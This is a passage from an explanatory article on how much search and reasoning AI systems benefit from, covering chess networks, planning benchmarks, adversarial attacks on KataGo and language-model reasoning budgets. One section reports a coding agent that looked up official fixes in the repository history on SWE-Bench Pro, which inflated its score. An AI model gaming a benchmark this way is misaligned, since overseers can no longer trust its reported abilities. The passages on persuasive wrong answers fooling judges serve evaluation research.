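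Before training, the team removed the positions that only a pawn promotion can produce, such as a board with three white queens, and kept them as test cases. There were about 2.5 million of these among the 528 million positions. The team also added shuffled starting positions to the tests, including all 959 new ones from Fischer Random chess, or Chess960, which rearranges the back row but keeps the king between the rooks and the bishops on opposite colours. Another, artificial set gave White 2 to 4 rooks and up to 15 knights against a lone king.

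| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish 17 | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Fischer Random starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
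| Other shuffled starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network almost always followed the rules, making only four illegal moves in the 1,000 puzzles with promoted pieces. All four moved a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields its king, and 342 of the puzzles had a pinned piece. Pieces move the same way in every game, so hundreds of millions of ordinary positions are enough to teach the network how they move.

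Small error rates still add up over a game. In full games, 99.92% of the network's moves were legal in standard chess, 99.36% in Fischer Random and 95.96% in Horde, a variant with a different goal. If errors were independent, the network would try at least one illegal move over 40 moves in 3% of standard games, 23% of Fischer Random games and 81% of Horde games. A few lines of code that list the legal moves would prevent this.

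### Why agreement with Stockfish can mislead

The puzzles come from Lichess, which picks positions where one move is clearly better than the rest, so agreement with Stockfish measures skill there. The unfamiliar pieces hurt the network's performance only slightly. It found the entire winning sequence in 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles and 58.8% of the ordinary ones.

Agreement with Stockfish means much less in an opening. Several first moves are about equally good, so the network can differ from Stockfish and still play well, or match it by accident. A starting position has at most 20 legal moves, 16 by pawns and 4 by knights. When the network and Stockfish move a pawn, they nearly always advance it two squares, which leaves about 12 candidates. If Stockfish's top ten all came from those 12, choosing among them at random would produce a top-ten move 83% of the time. The network does so 88.8%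 of the time, which is barely better.

The team's counts of first moves show that the network adjusted little. It opened with d2–d4 or c2–c4 in 72% of the 959 Fischer Random positions, while Stockfish chose one of those moves in 28%. Given how often each player chose each move, the network would have matched Stockfish about 12% of the time even if it had ignored where the pieces stood. The two agreed 22.7% of the time, so the arrangement had some influence on the network's choice, but not much.

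The 2% in the last row is also hard to interpret. With two rooks and a dozen knights against a lone king, White has many winning moves, and Stockfish's choice among them is partly arbitrary.

### Full games with new starts and a new goal

Full games are a better test. The network played 100 games against each of five versions of Stockfish, weakened to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. Level 2 is rated roughly 1570 to 1720 in standard chess. In the Fischer Random games, a strong version of Stockfish first played ten moves for each side, so the network had to handle unfamiliar middlegames as well as unfamiliar openings.

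Horde changes Black's goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing every white piece. White still wins by checkmate. The table gives ratings within each tournament, and each tournament's ratings average zero.

| Player | Standard | Fischer Random | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 | 384 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 | 239 |
| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 | 10 |
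| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 | −61 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 | −223 |
| The network | 88 | −110 | −350 |
| The network's rank | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| The network's score | 61% | 36% | 15% |

Shuffling the pieces lowered the network's rating by 224 to 253 points relative to each of the five Stockfish versions. The gap between the strongest and weakest Stockfish versions barely changed, from 458 points to 467. Because ratings are relative, the tournament can't show whether the Stockfish versions also played slightly worse, but it shows that the network lost far more strength.

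Stockfish needed no retraining for Fischer Random because it examines the moves available from whatever position it gets. The Stockfish team reported that version 18 plays better than version 17 in both Fischer Random and standard chess.

Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, because it plays for checkmate and White has no king to attack. The team instead used Fairy-Stockfish, whose programmers had built in the rules and goals of many variants. So search adapted to the new goal only after people had written it into the program. Nobody could give the network a new goal without retraining it, because its only input is the board.

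The network still won 31 of its 250 Horde games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins for Black, but its results table and the 15% score both imply that 76 is the total for both colours.) Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so what the network had learned there partly suited Black's new goal.

The network's performance dropped less against people and bots on Lichess. Its rating was higher than that of 48.5% of players in fast standard games, 42.9% in Fischer Random and 8.4% in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too. That is plausible, but the mix of opponents also changed. The network faced people in 14% of its fast standard games and 57% of its Fischer Random games, and it played only 100 games of each.

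### Why this network is weak for its size

This network rated about 1550 on Lichess, mostly against bots, while DeepMind's network of the same size rated 2299 against bots. The difference probably comes from training. DeepMind's network trained on all 15.3 billion move values in ChessBench, while this one trained on only the best move in each of about 525 million positions. The newer team also used smaller batches, so its network processed about 2.6 billion examples in total, compared with 41 billion for DeepMind's.

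Ruoss and colleagues compared two kinds of training target on a smaller network with 9 million parameters. The network solved 83.3% of test puzzles when trained on the value of every move and 65.7% when trained on only the best moves. Most of the difference disappeared when both versions were given the same number of examples, so the amount of data seems to matter more than the type of target.

Unlike DeepMind's network, Mészáros and colleagues' network picks its move in one pass and has no added rule against repeating positions, and 41% of its fast games on Lichess ended in draws. The loss of 224 to 253 points was measured on one modest imitation of Stockfish, and a stronger network playing without search might lose less when the pieces are rearranged.

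### Cues that stand in for rules

Well before these chess tests, researchers had found networks that scored highly without learning the underlying rule. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) describes training BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. BERT scored very well on new problems of the kind it had trained on, but failed on problems that used the same logic and were generated in a different way. It had learned statistical features of the examples instead of the reasoning.

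A small example shows how such features arise. Suppose a puzzle states that A is true, gives rules of the form "if B then C" using the letters A, B, C and D, and asks whether D follows. There are 12 possible rules. D follows in 20% of puzzles with two randomly chosen rules and in 79% of puzzles with six. A program that answers "no" to every two-rule puzzle and "yes" to every six-rule puzzle would therefore be right about 80% of the time without applying any rules. Its score would drop to 50% on a test of six-rule puzzles where half the correct answers are "no".

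The test's designer could balance the number of rules, but other cues would remain, such as how many rules end in D. The 2022 paper argues that such cues come with the task and can be too numerous and complicated to remove from training data.

A method that applies the rules step by step gets every one of these puzzles right, however the designer chose them. It starts with A, adds every letter that some rule makes true, and repeats until nothing new appears. With four letters, that takes at most three rounds.

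### Planning puzzles with the names removed

The words in a puzzle are another possible cue. If a puzzle mentions trucks, packages and cities, a language model can draw on what it has read about deliveries. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, removed this help by replacing every name with a random string, which left the puzzle's structure unchanged. For example, an action that drives a truck between connected cities might become one that changes the "qel" of a "vop" from one "zun" to another.

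Their tasks use a formal language to list the objects, the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions and effects of each allowed action. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The team generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, 360 in all. Some involve stacking up to 477 blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 steps. Any valid plan counted as a solution, and a separate program checked every one.

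The language models could write long reasoning before answering, but had no software tools. So both the models and the planners were searching, the models in text and the planners with hand-designed algorithms. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

| Solver | Tasks solved with normal names | With random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
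| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

Renaming can't affect a classical planner, which only checks whether two labels match. Renaming affected every language model that had solved anything, but the strongest one solved only 14 fewer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote more reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, using extra computation to make up for part of the missing information.

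Gemini's lead over the individual planners on tasks with normal names would disappear if the three planners in the study were run together. They have different strengths, and taking the best one in each domain gives a total of 253 solved tasks, compared with Gemini's 245. Running all three in parallel on every task would solve at least 253 and need only three processor cores.

### Recognising a puzzle without its name

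Replacing a puzzle's names with random ones doesn't guarantee that a model will find it unfamiliar. Corrêa and colleagues found in Gemini 3.1 Pro's visible reasoning that the model often identified the original puzzle from its structure. For example, it recognised Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, even though every word had changed. The model identified the original puzzle consistently in four domains and never in the other four.

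| Domain | Best planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro, normal names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | yes |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | yes |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | yes |
| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 30 | 34 | yes |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | no |
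| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | no |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | no |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | no |

If the model depended on recalling familiar puzzles, it should have done much worse in the domains it did not recognise. It lost seven tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is fairly good evidence against simple recall. But the two groups contain different puzzles, and a model can benefit from earlier exposure without mentioning it in its reasoning.

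The scores also contain some noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks after the renaming, which can't have made them easier. A difference of a few tasks, such as Gemini's 231 against the planner's 234, is therefore too small to show which is better.

The differences between domains are much larger. The model excels in domains where a plan repeats the same short pattern many times, such as Childsnack and Spanner, but falls far behind the planner in Rovers.

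The two approaches differ more clearly in the computing resources they need than in their scores. The planners typically finish a task within seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, and Corrêa and colleagues put the language models' energy use at orders of magnitude more than the planners'. On tasks like these, hand-designed search is reliable and uses far less compute, provided that someone has already written the formal description. A language model can produce that description from an ordinary request, but a planner can't.

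Language models have improved quickly at planning. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine earlier models on 93 older competition problems. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, each solved 63.4%, while the planner Fast Downward failed on only two problems. Reasoning raised Claude's score from 58.1% to 63.4% and that of Google's Gemini 2 Flash from 23.7% to 35.5%. It also raised Claude's average time from 29 seconds to 113, and o1 averaged 141.

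Corrêa and colleagues tested no model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since, so 231 is best read as a lower bound on what current language models can do with random names.

### A Go program that misjudges a ring

Search adapted to shuffled chess pieces because its rules were still correct and its evaluation still worked well enough. In Go, an opponent can steer a program into positions where its evaluation fails badly.

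Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide Monte Carlo tree search. Its training games contained the positions that arise when two strong players with the same habits play each other.

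Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but had no access to the weights.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

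A new attacker, trained with the rule in place, found a deeper flaw. It lures KataGo into surrounding a small group so that KataGo's own stones form a ring, and then it surrounds the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

### How far more search helped

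KataGo without search lost to this attacker in all 1,048 test games. With 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to play far better than any human, it lost 97% of games. With a million simulations it lost 82%, and with ten million it lost 72%. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on expensive consumer hardware.

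Search struggles here because every simulation relies on the same network that makes the mistake. That network scores the ring as safe until just before its capture, so it doesn't guide the search toward a rescue. By the time the capture is close enough for the search tree to reach, it may be too late to save the ring. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, similarly suggested that the network may rate the crucial moves so low that the search doesn't find the danger without an enormous number of simulations. Nobody has tested that explanation fully.

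Two other strong programs share KataGo's flaw. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the attacker's games, learned its strategy, and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat anyone.

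### Defences that held only against old attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but other researchers kept training new attackers, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) describe in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 simulations comes from *Beyond the Board*.

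| KataGo network | Simulations per move | Games won by the best attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

More search helps each defended network a lot. Sixteen times as many simulations cut the December 2023 network's losses from 65% to 27%. But the next attacker won 56% of its games at that same search budget. Comparing rows for different years doesn't isolate the effect of the defence, because the attackers also had more training each time.

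Tseng and colleagues tried two stronger defences. First, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The final network lost only a few percent of its games to earlier attackers, but a further round of training produced an attacker that won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 simulations. Second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer reached professional strength, but ring attacks beat it too.

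They also found an unrelated weakness that let one attacker win 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations. The attacker got the network to give away two stones for nothing, though this worked less well against deeper search.

To a person, the different rings look much alike and are equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never learn to judge these shapes properly. Training against a wider range of opponents might help, but it would take more compute.

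In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues got further on one measure. Their network, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixes transformer and convolutional layers, and it cut the estimated success of the ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test used 24 games by the original attacker, so it doesn't show that the network would hold up against an attacker trained to beat it. Tseng's defended networks also did well against old attacks and then lost to new ones.

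In 2026, two leading Go players showed that ordinary and odd play fare differently against these programs. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he started each game with two extra stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. He had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won it with solid, conventional play that avoided fights.

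In August, the former world number one Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing nonsense, even when they give the program nine handicap stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported his remarks, including his claim that he would have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 had he known the trick. He didn't name the programs or say how much search they were allowed, so his account is weaker evidence than the controlled matches against the May 2024 network.

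## When does more search stop helping?

KataGo usually lost to the ring attack even with more than an hour to search before each move. Few users would wait that long, so a system needs a rule for when to stop searching and act. The standard rule compares the likely improvement from the next piece of computation with the time, money or energy it uses.

### The value of one more step

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a theory of "rational metareasoning", which means reasoning about how much to reason. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of getting it. For a single step c:

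value of c = (expected value of the best choice after c) − (value of the best choice now) − (cost of c)

The system should keep going while some step has a positive value, and act when none does.

Suppose a van can reach its next customer by motorway in exactly 60 minutes. Three other roads might be faster. A program can check the traffic on one road at a time, and the van waits two minutes for each check.

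| Road | Chance that it is clear | Minutes if clear | Minutes if busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 44 | 80 |
| B | 50% | 50 | 74 |
| C | 20% | 46 | 70 |

Each of these roads averages more than 60 minutes, so without any checks the van should take the motorway. Checking A has a 50% chance of saving 16 minutes, so its value is 8 minutes minus 2 for the check, or 6 minutes. The same calculation gives 3 minutes for B and 0.8 for C. The program checks A and finds it busy, then checks B and finds it clear. B now takes 50 minutes, and checking C has a 20% chance of saving 4 more. That check is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 minutes, so the program should stop checking and send the van down B.

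Checking C was worthwhile before the program knew about B, and it would still be worthwhile if each check took half a minute. The right stopping point therefore depends on the problem, what the search has already found, and how much is lost by waiting.

This one-step formula counts only the benefit of the next computation. The full definition also counts the benefit of later computations, and *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes it as intractable in general. A system using the one-step formula can stop searching too early, for example when a chess sacrifice looks bad until the search is three moves deep. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same theory to language models, treating each stretch of written reasoning as a computation that uses resources.

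### Stopping at any moment

A user can interrupt an anytime algorithm at any point and still get its best answer so far. The 2-opt method is an example because it always has a complete route and only replaces it with a shorter one, whereas the Held–Karp algorithm, stopped halfway, has a large table of partial paths but no route. Some exact solvers also keep a lower limit on the best possible length, as the RAND team did for its tour of American cities. The user can then see that the current route is, say, at most 2% too long, and decide whether to let the solver continue.

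*ThinkJev* (2026) gets answers at many reasoning budgets from one run of a language model. The model writes a single chain of thought of up to 4,096 tokens. At 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, a program copies the model's stored internal state, adds a sentence to the copy that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer, and records the answer while the original chain continues. This avoids generating the early reasoning again for each budget.

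### How quickly the returns shrink

Extra search usually helps less and less, as in the chess and Fog of War tests. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured this for two open language models with 32 billion parameters, using 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. When a model was about to finish early, their program added "Wait" to make it continue, and when the budget ran out, it made the model answer.

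| Reasoning tokens | DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

For the DeepSeek model, the first 3,500 extra tokens added 18.3 percentage points to accuracy, the next 4,000 added 7.3, and the 4,000 after that added 2.0. The final drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60, so the table shows that accuracy levels off but is only weak evidence that it falls. The paper also claims that long reasoning changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, which doesn't fit its own figures. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they show 61 changes for the worse and 43 for the better, yet accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

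The best token budget also depends on problem difficulty. On the MATH competition benchmark, the easiest problems needed only about 1,000 tokens, while the hardest benefited from up to 7,500.

More reasoning adds little when a model is already near its limit on a task. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can choose which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Going from low to the highest effort raised GPT-5.5 from 95.0% to 95.6% and lowered Grok 4.3 from 93.1% to 92.9%, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano gained over seven points. More reasoning also helps little when a model misreads its input, as models did with the pictures in the 85 visual puzzles of *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026). GPT-5.5 cost almost 100 times as much per puzzle at its highest effort as with no reasoning, but its accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%, far below what people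 score.

More search keeps helping for much longer when a system can test its own work. In cybersecurity, an agent that tries an exploit learns at once whether it worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents with widely varying token budgets, and its *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget under 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions without such feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind this work, also found large gains beyond the usual budgets in research mathematics and much smaller ones in software engineering.

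*Sanzaru* (2026) suggests that testing only small budgets can understate the benefit of more reasoning. It tests teams of language models that must coordinate although each member has different information and can say little to the others. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes without reasoning, 30.6% with up to 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit, so removing the limit helped more than adding the first 4,096 tokens.

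### When look-ahead magnifies errors

In some games, looking further ahead makes decisions worse, because search relies on imperfect scores and choosing the highest one favors overestimates. Suppose a program rates positions as "won" or "lost", and rates a lost position as won 10% of the time. If it instead rates the results of the ten moves available from that position, all of which lose, a single false "won" is enough to mislead it. With independent errors, that happens 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time.

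The opposite error, mistaking a won position for a lost one, becomes less likely. If all ten moves win, the program makes this error only when it misjudges every one of them. Whether deeper search helps or hurts therefore depends on the structure of the game.

Researchers found in the early 1980s that more search could lead to worse decisions in artificial games, and they named this "pathology", according to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022). Dana Nau and colleagues later traced it to three features: many moves per position, little similarity between the values of neighbouring positions, and an evaluation with few distinct scores. With only two possible scores, every error is a complete reversal. Most real games don't have the problem because neighbouring positions usually have similar values, though it occurs in parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah.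 The 2022 paper also found pathology in Monte Carlo tree search, in a family of artificial games.

Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested a possible remedy by running one program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse when the function recognised wins only at the end of the game, but not when it also recognised wins along the way.

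### When search finds answers that fool the judge

Language models often run a different kind of search. The model writes many answers, a second model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. As the program collects more answers, it becomes more likely that one of them is wrong but gets a high score.

In a hypothetical example, a judge gives a score of 8 to the 30% of a model's answers that are right, 5 to the 69% that are plainly wrong, and 9 to the 1% that are wrong but persuasive. The program returns a right answer if the batch contains at least one right answer and no persuasive wrong one. For a batch of k answers, the probability of this is 0.99ᵏ − 0.69ᵏ.

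| Answers collected | 1 | 4 | 10 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning a right one | 30% | 73% | 88% | 53% | 37% |

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, proved a similar result for a simple statistical model. If the judge's standard is close to the truth, collecting more answers always reduces the error, and with a perfect judge the error falls in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of answers. If the judge's standard is far off, there is a best number of answers, beyond which the error grows. They also found a best number when small language models answered school mathematics questions and another model scored them.

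One suggested approach is to pick an answer at random with a preference for high scores, which gives a rare but impressive mistake less influence than always taking the top-scoring answer. Another is to keep only the answers the model produces often and let the judge choose among those. In the example, that would usually discard the persuasive 1%.

Coding agents can get misleadingly high test scores even when no judge model is involved. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems. The project's stored history sometimes contained the official fix, and the agent read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. When the team removed the history and restricted internet access, the agent's score at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent improvement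 in problem solving at higher effort therefore came from looking up the fix more often.

### When a model abandons a right answer

A reasoning model can also reach the right answer and then switch to a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) split each chain of thought into steps at its line breaks and made the model answer after every step, to see where the right answer first appeared and whether the model kept it to the end.

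| Model and test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA (graduate science) | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The last column is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because it uses the answer key to decide when to stop. It also overstates the accuracy of models that keep changing their answers. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that named each of them at some point would score 100%. This is less of a problem for AIME, whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. In a third of the AIME cases, the model reached a right answer and then abandoned it, which is too often to dismiss.

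A separate model classified 4,842 of these reversals from tests with pictures. It attributed most to faulty logic or misreading the image, and few to arithmetic errors. In one case, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then wrongly concluded that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five.

A practical stopping rule recovers none of this loss. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping a chain once its answer had stayed the same for several steps in a row. With a wait of two steps, the average chain fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1 and accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%. The rule cuts off chains that would have reached the right answer later.

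Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy on easy questions that contain distractions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models had to do a simple count from a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematical puzzles. Three Claude models from 2025 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly perfect at every length. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted five answers to each question by length and found that, when the prompt contained misleading material, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark. This doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors, since a model may write more because it is already confused.

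### One long answer or several short ones

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares using a fixed number of tokens on one long chain of thought with using them on several independent ones, followed by a vote. The tests ran a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. By default, the model wrote 385 tokens on average and got 82.2% of answers right. Adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop raised accuracy to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but accuracy then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Using the same 16,000 tokens to generate about 40 separate answers and taking the most common one gave roughly 92%.

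The team's explanation is that forcing an AI model to keep thinking mostly scatters its answers. In the team's mathematical model, the typical answer misses the target by a distance d, and more scatter helps until the combined variance of the answers and the target reaches d², then hurts. But the mathematical model assumes that extra thinking never moves the typical answer closer to the truth, so it can't support the paper's claim that the early gains are an illusion. The test also made a small AI model continue after it had finished, which is harsher than letting a model decide to think for longer.

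Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, went further and made the model skip its thinking stage. They used the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model as Zhou and colleagues and began its reply with a statement that it had finished thinking. The model still wrote out a worked solution, so this is a short chain of thought, not a single pass. In the rows for several answers, both versions have the same limit per answer and therefore about the same delay.

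| Mathematics test | Token limit per answer | With reasoning | Reasoning disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023, one answer | 700 | 28.9% | 51.3% |
| AMC 2023, several answers combined | 2,400 | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| AIME 2024, several answers combined | 3,500 | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, several answers combined | 3,500 | 30.0% | 33.3% |

Each of the two AIME differences amounts to one problem out of 30. The large gap in the first row is partly due to the 700-token limit, which cuts off a reasoning model in the middle of its exploration, while the short version has often finished. With around 3,500 tokens and a single answer, reasoning did better, and on programming tasks it did better even at small budgets.

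The strongest results for short answers are reductions in delay. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, combining several short answers scored 55.8%, against 54.1% for one unrestricted chain of thought that took nine times as long. In formal proofs, where one success is enough because a program can check every attempt, parallel short attempts matched full reasoning with a seventh of the delay and a quarter of the tokens.

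Parallel answers stop helping when every step needs the result of the one before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on long sequences of simple operations, and a vote among short answers did not match a chain of thought that used the same number of tokens, as the theory of serial depth would predict. Voting also reaches a limit quickly. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) found that, with reasoning switched off, the best method tested was to have a model summarise several answers into one, but adding more answers brought no further gain.

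### Choosing how much to think

Many providers now offer an effort setting, but it can work differently from one model to another. According to Sun and colleagues, Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning when a budget runs out, while Kimi K3's developers trained it with a penalty for exceeding a token limit. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with an effort value and a penalty for each token, which is close to the cost term in the value of computation.

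The tests covered eight recent models on two sets of exam questions and two sets of agent tasks. On software problems that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna then needed 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4, and because the model rereads the growing history on each call, the cost was 4.6 times as high as at low effort.

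Models sometimes also failed tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high, losing eight and gaining five. Each task ran only once, and a repeat test with four runs on another benchmark found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. The extra effort therefore didn't help on Terminal-Bench, but the result doesn't show that it did harm.

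A router sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slow one before either starts work. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router in August 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a fault in the router made GPT-5 seem much less capable on the first day. Even a working router has to judge difficulty from the question alone. Sun and colleagues asked models to pick their own effort level from the task description and found no consistent advantage over picking at random.

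Starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failure worked better. If a low-effort attempt costs a, a high-effort attempt costs b, and a fraction f of low-effort attempts fail, the average cost is a + f × b. If the low-effort attempt costs a fifth as much and succeeds 60% of the time, the average is 0.6b, which is 40% less than always using high effort. Questions that fail the first attempt take 20% longer than they would at high effort alone, if delay is proportional to cost. The table shows results from Terminal-Bench.

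| Model | Always highest effort | Low first, then highest | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

Four of the eight models cost more with this method on Terminal-Bench. On the exam questions, it saved money for every model, with median savings of 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA. The comparison favours the method, though, because it gets a second attempt after a failure while the fixed setting gets only one attempt. The method also relies on the benchmark's grader to detect the failure, and many real tasks have no such grader.

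The user's waiting time can cost more than running the agent. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage, and found that it made up over 80% of the total cost for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench. Counting it raised the saving from 4.8% to 19.5%. This valuation assumes the user does nothing else while the agent works.

Developers can also train a model to judge when to reason. *AdaptThink* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to choose between a full chain of thought and an empty one according to the difficulty of the problem. Caldarella and colleagues independently tested a similarly trained model, DualMind-VLM, which answers questions about images. It averaged 11.2 steps and 66.3% accuracy, compared with 23.4 steps and 66.6% for VL-Rethinker, whose training encourages reasoning. By that measure, about half of VL-Rethinker's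 reasoning was unnecessary, although the two models may differ in other ways too.

### Paying in training or at answer time

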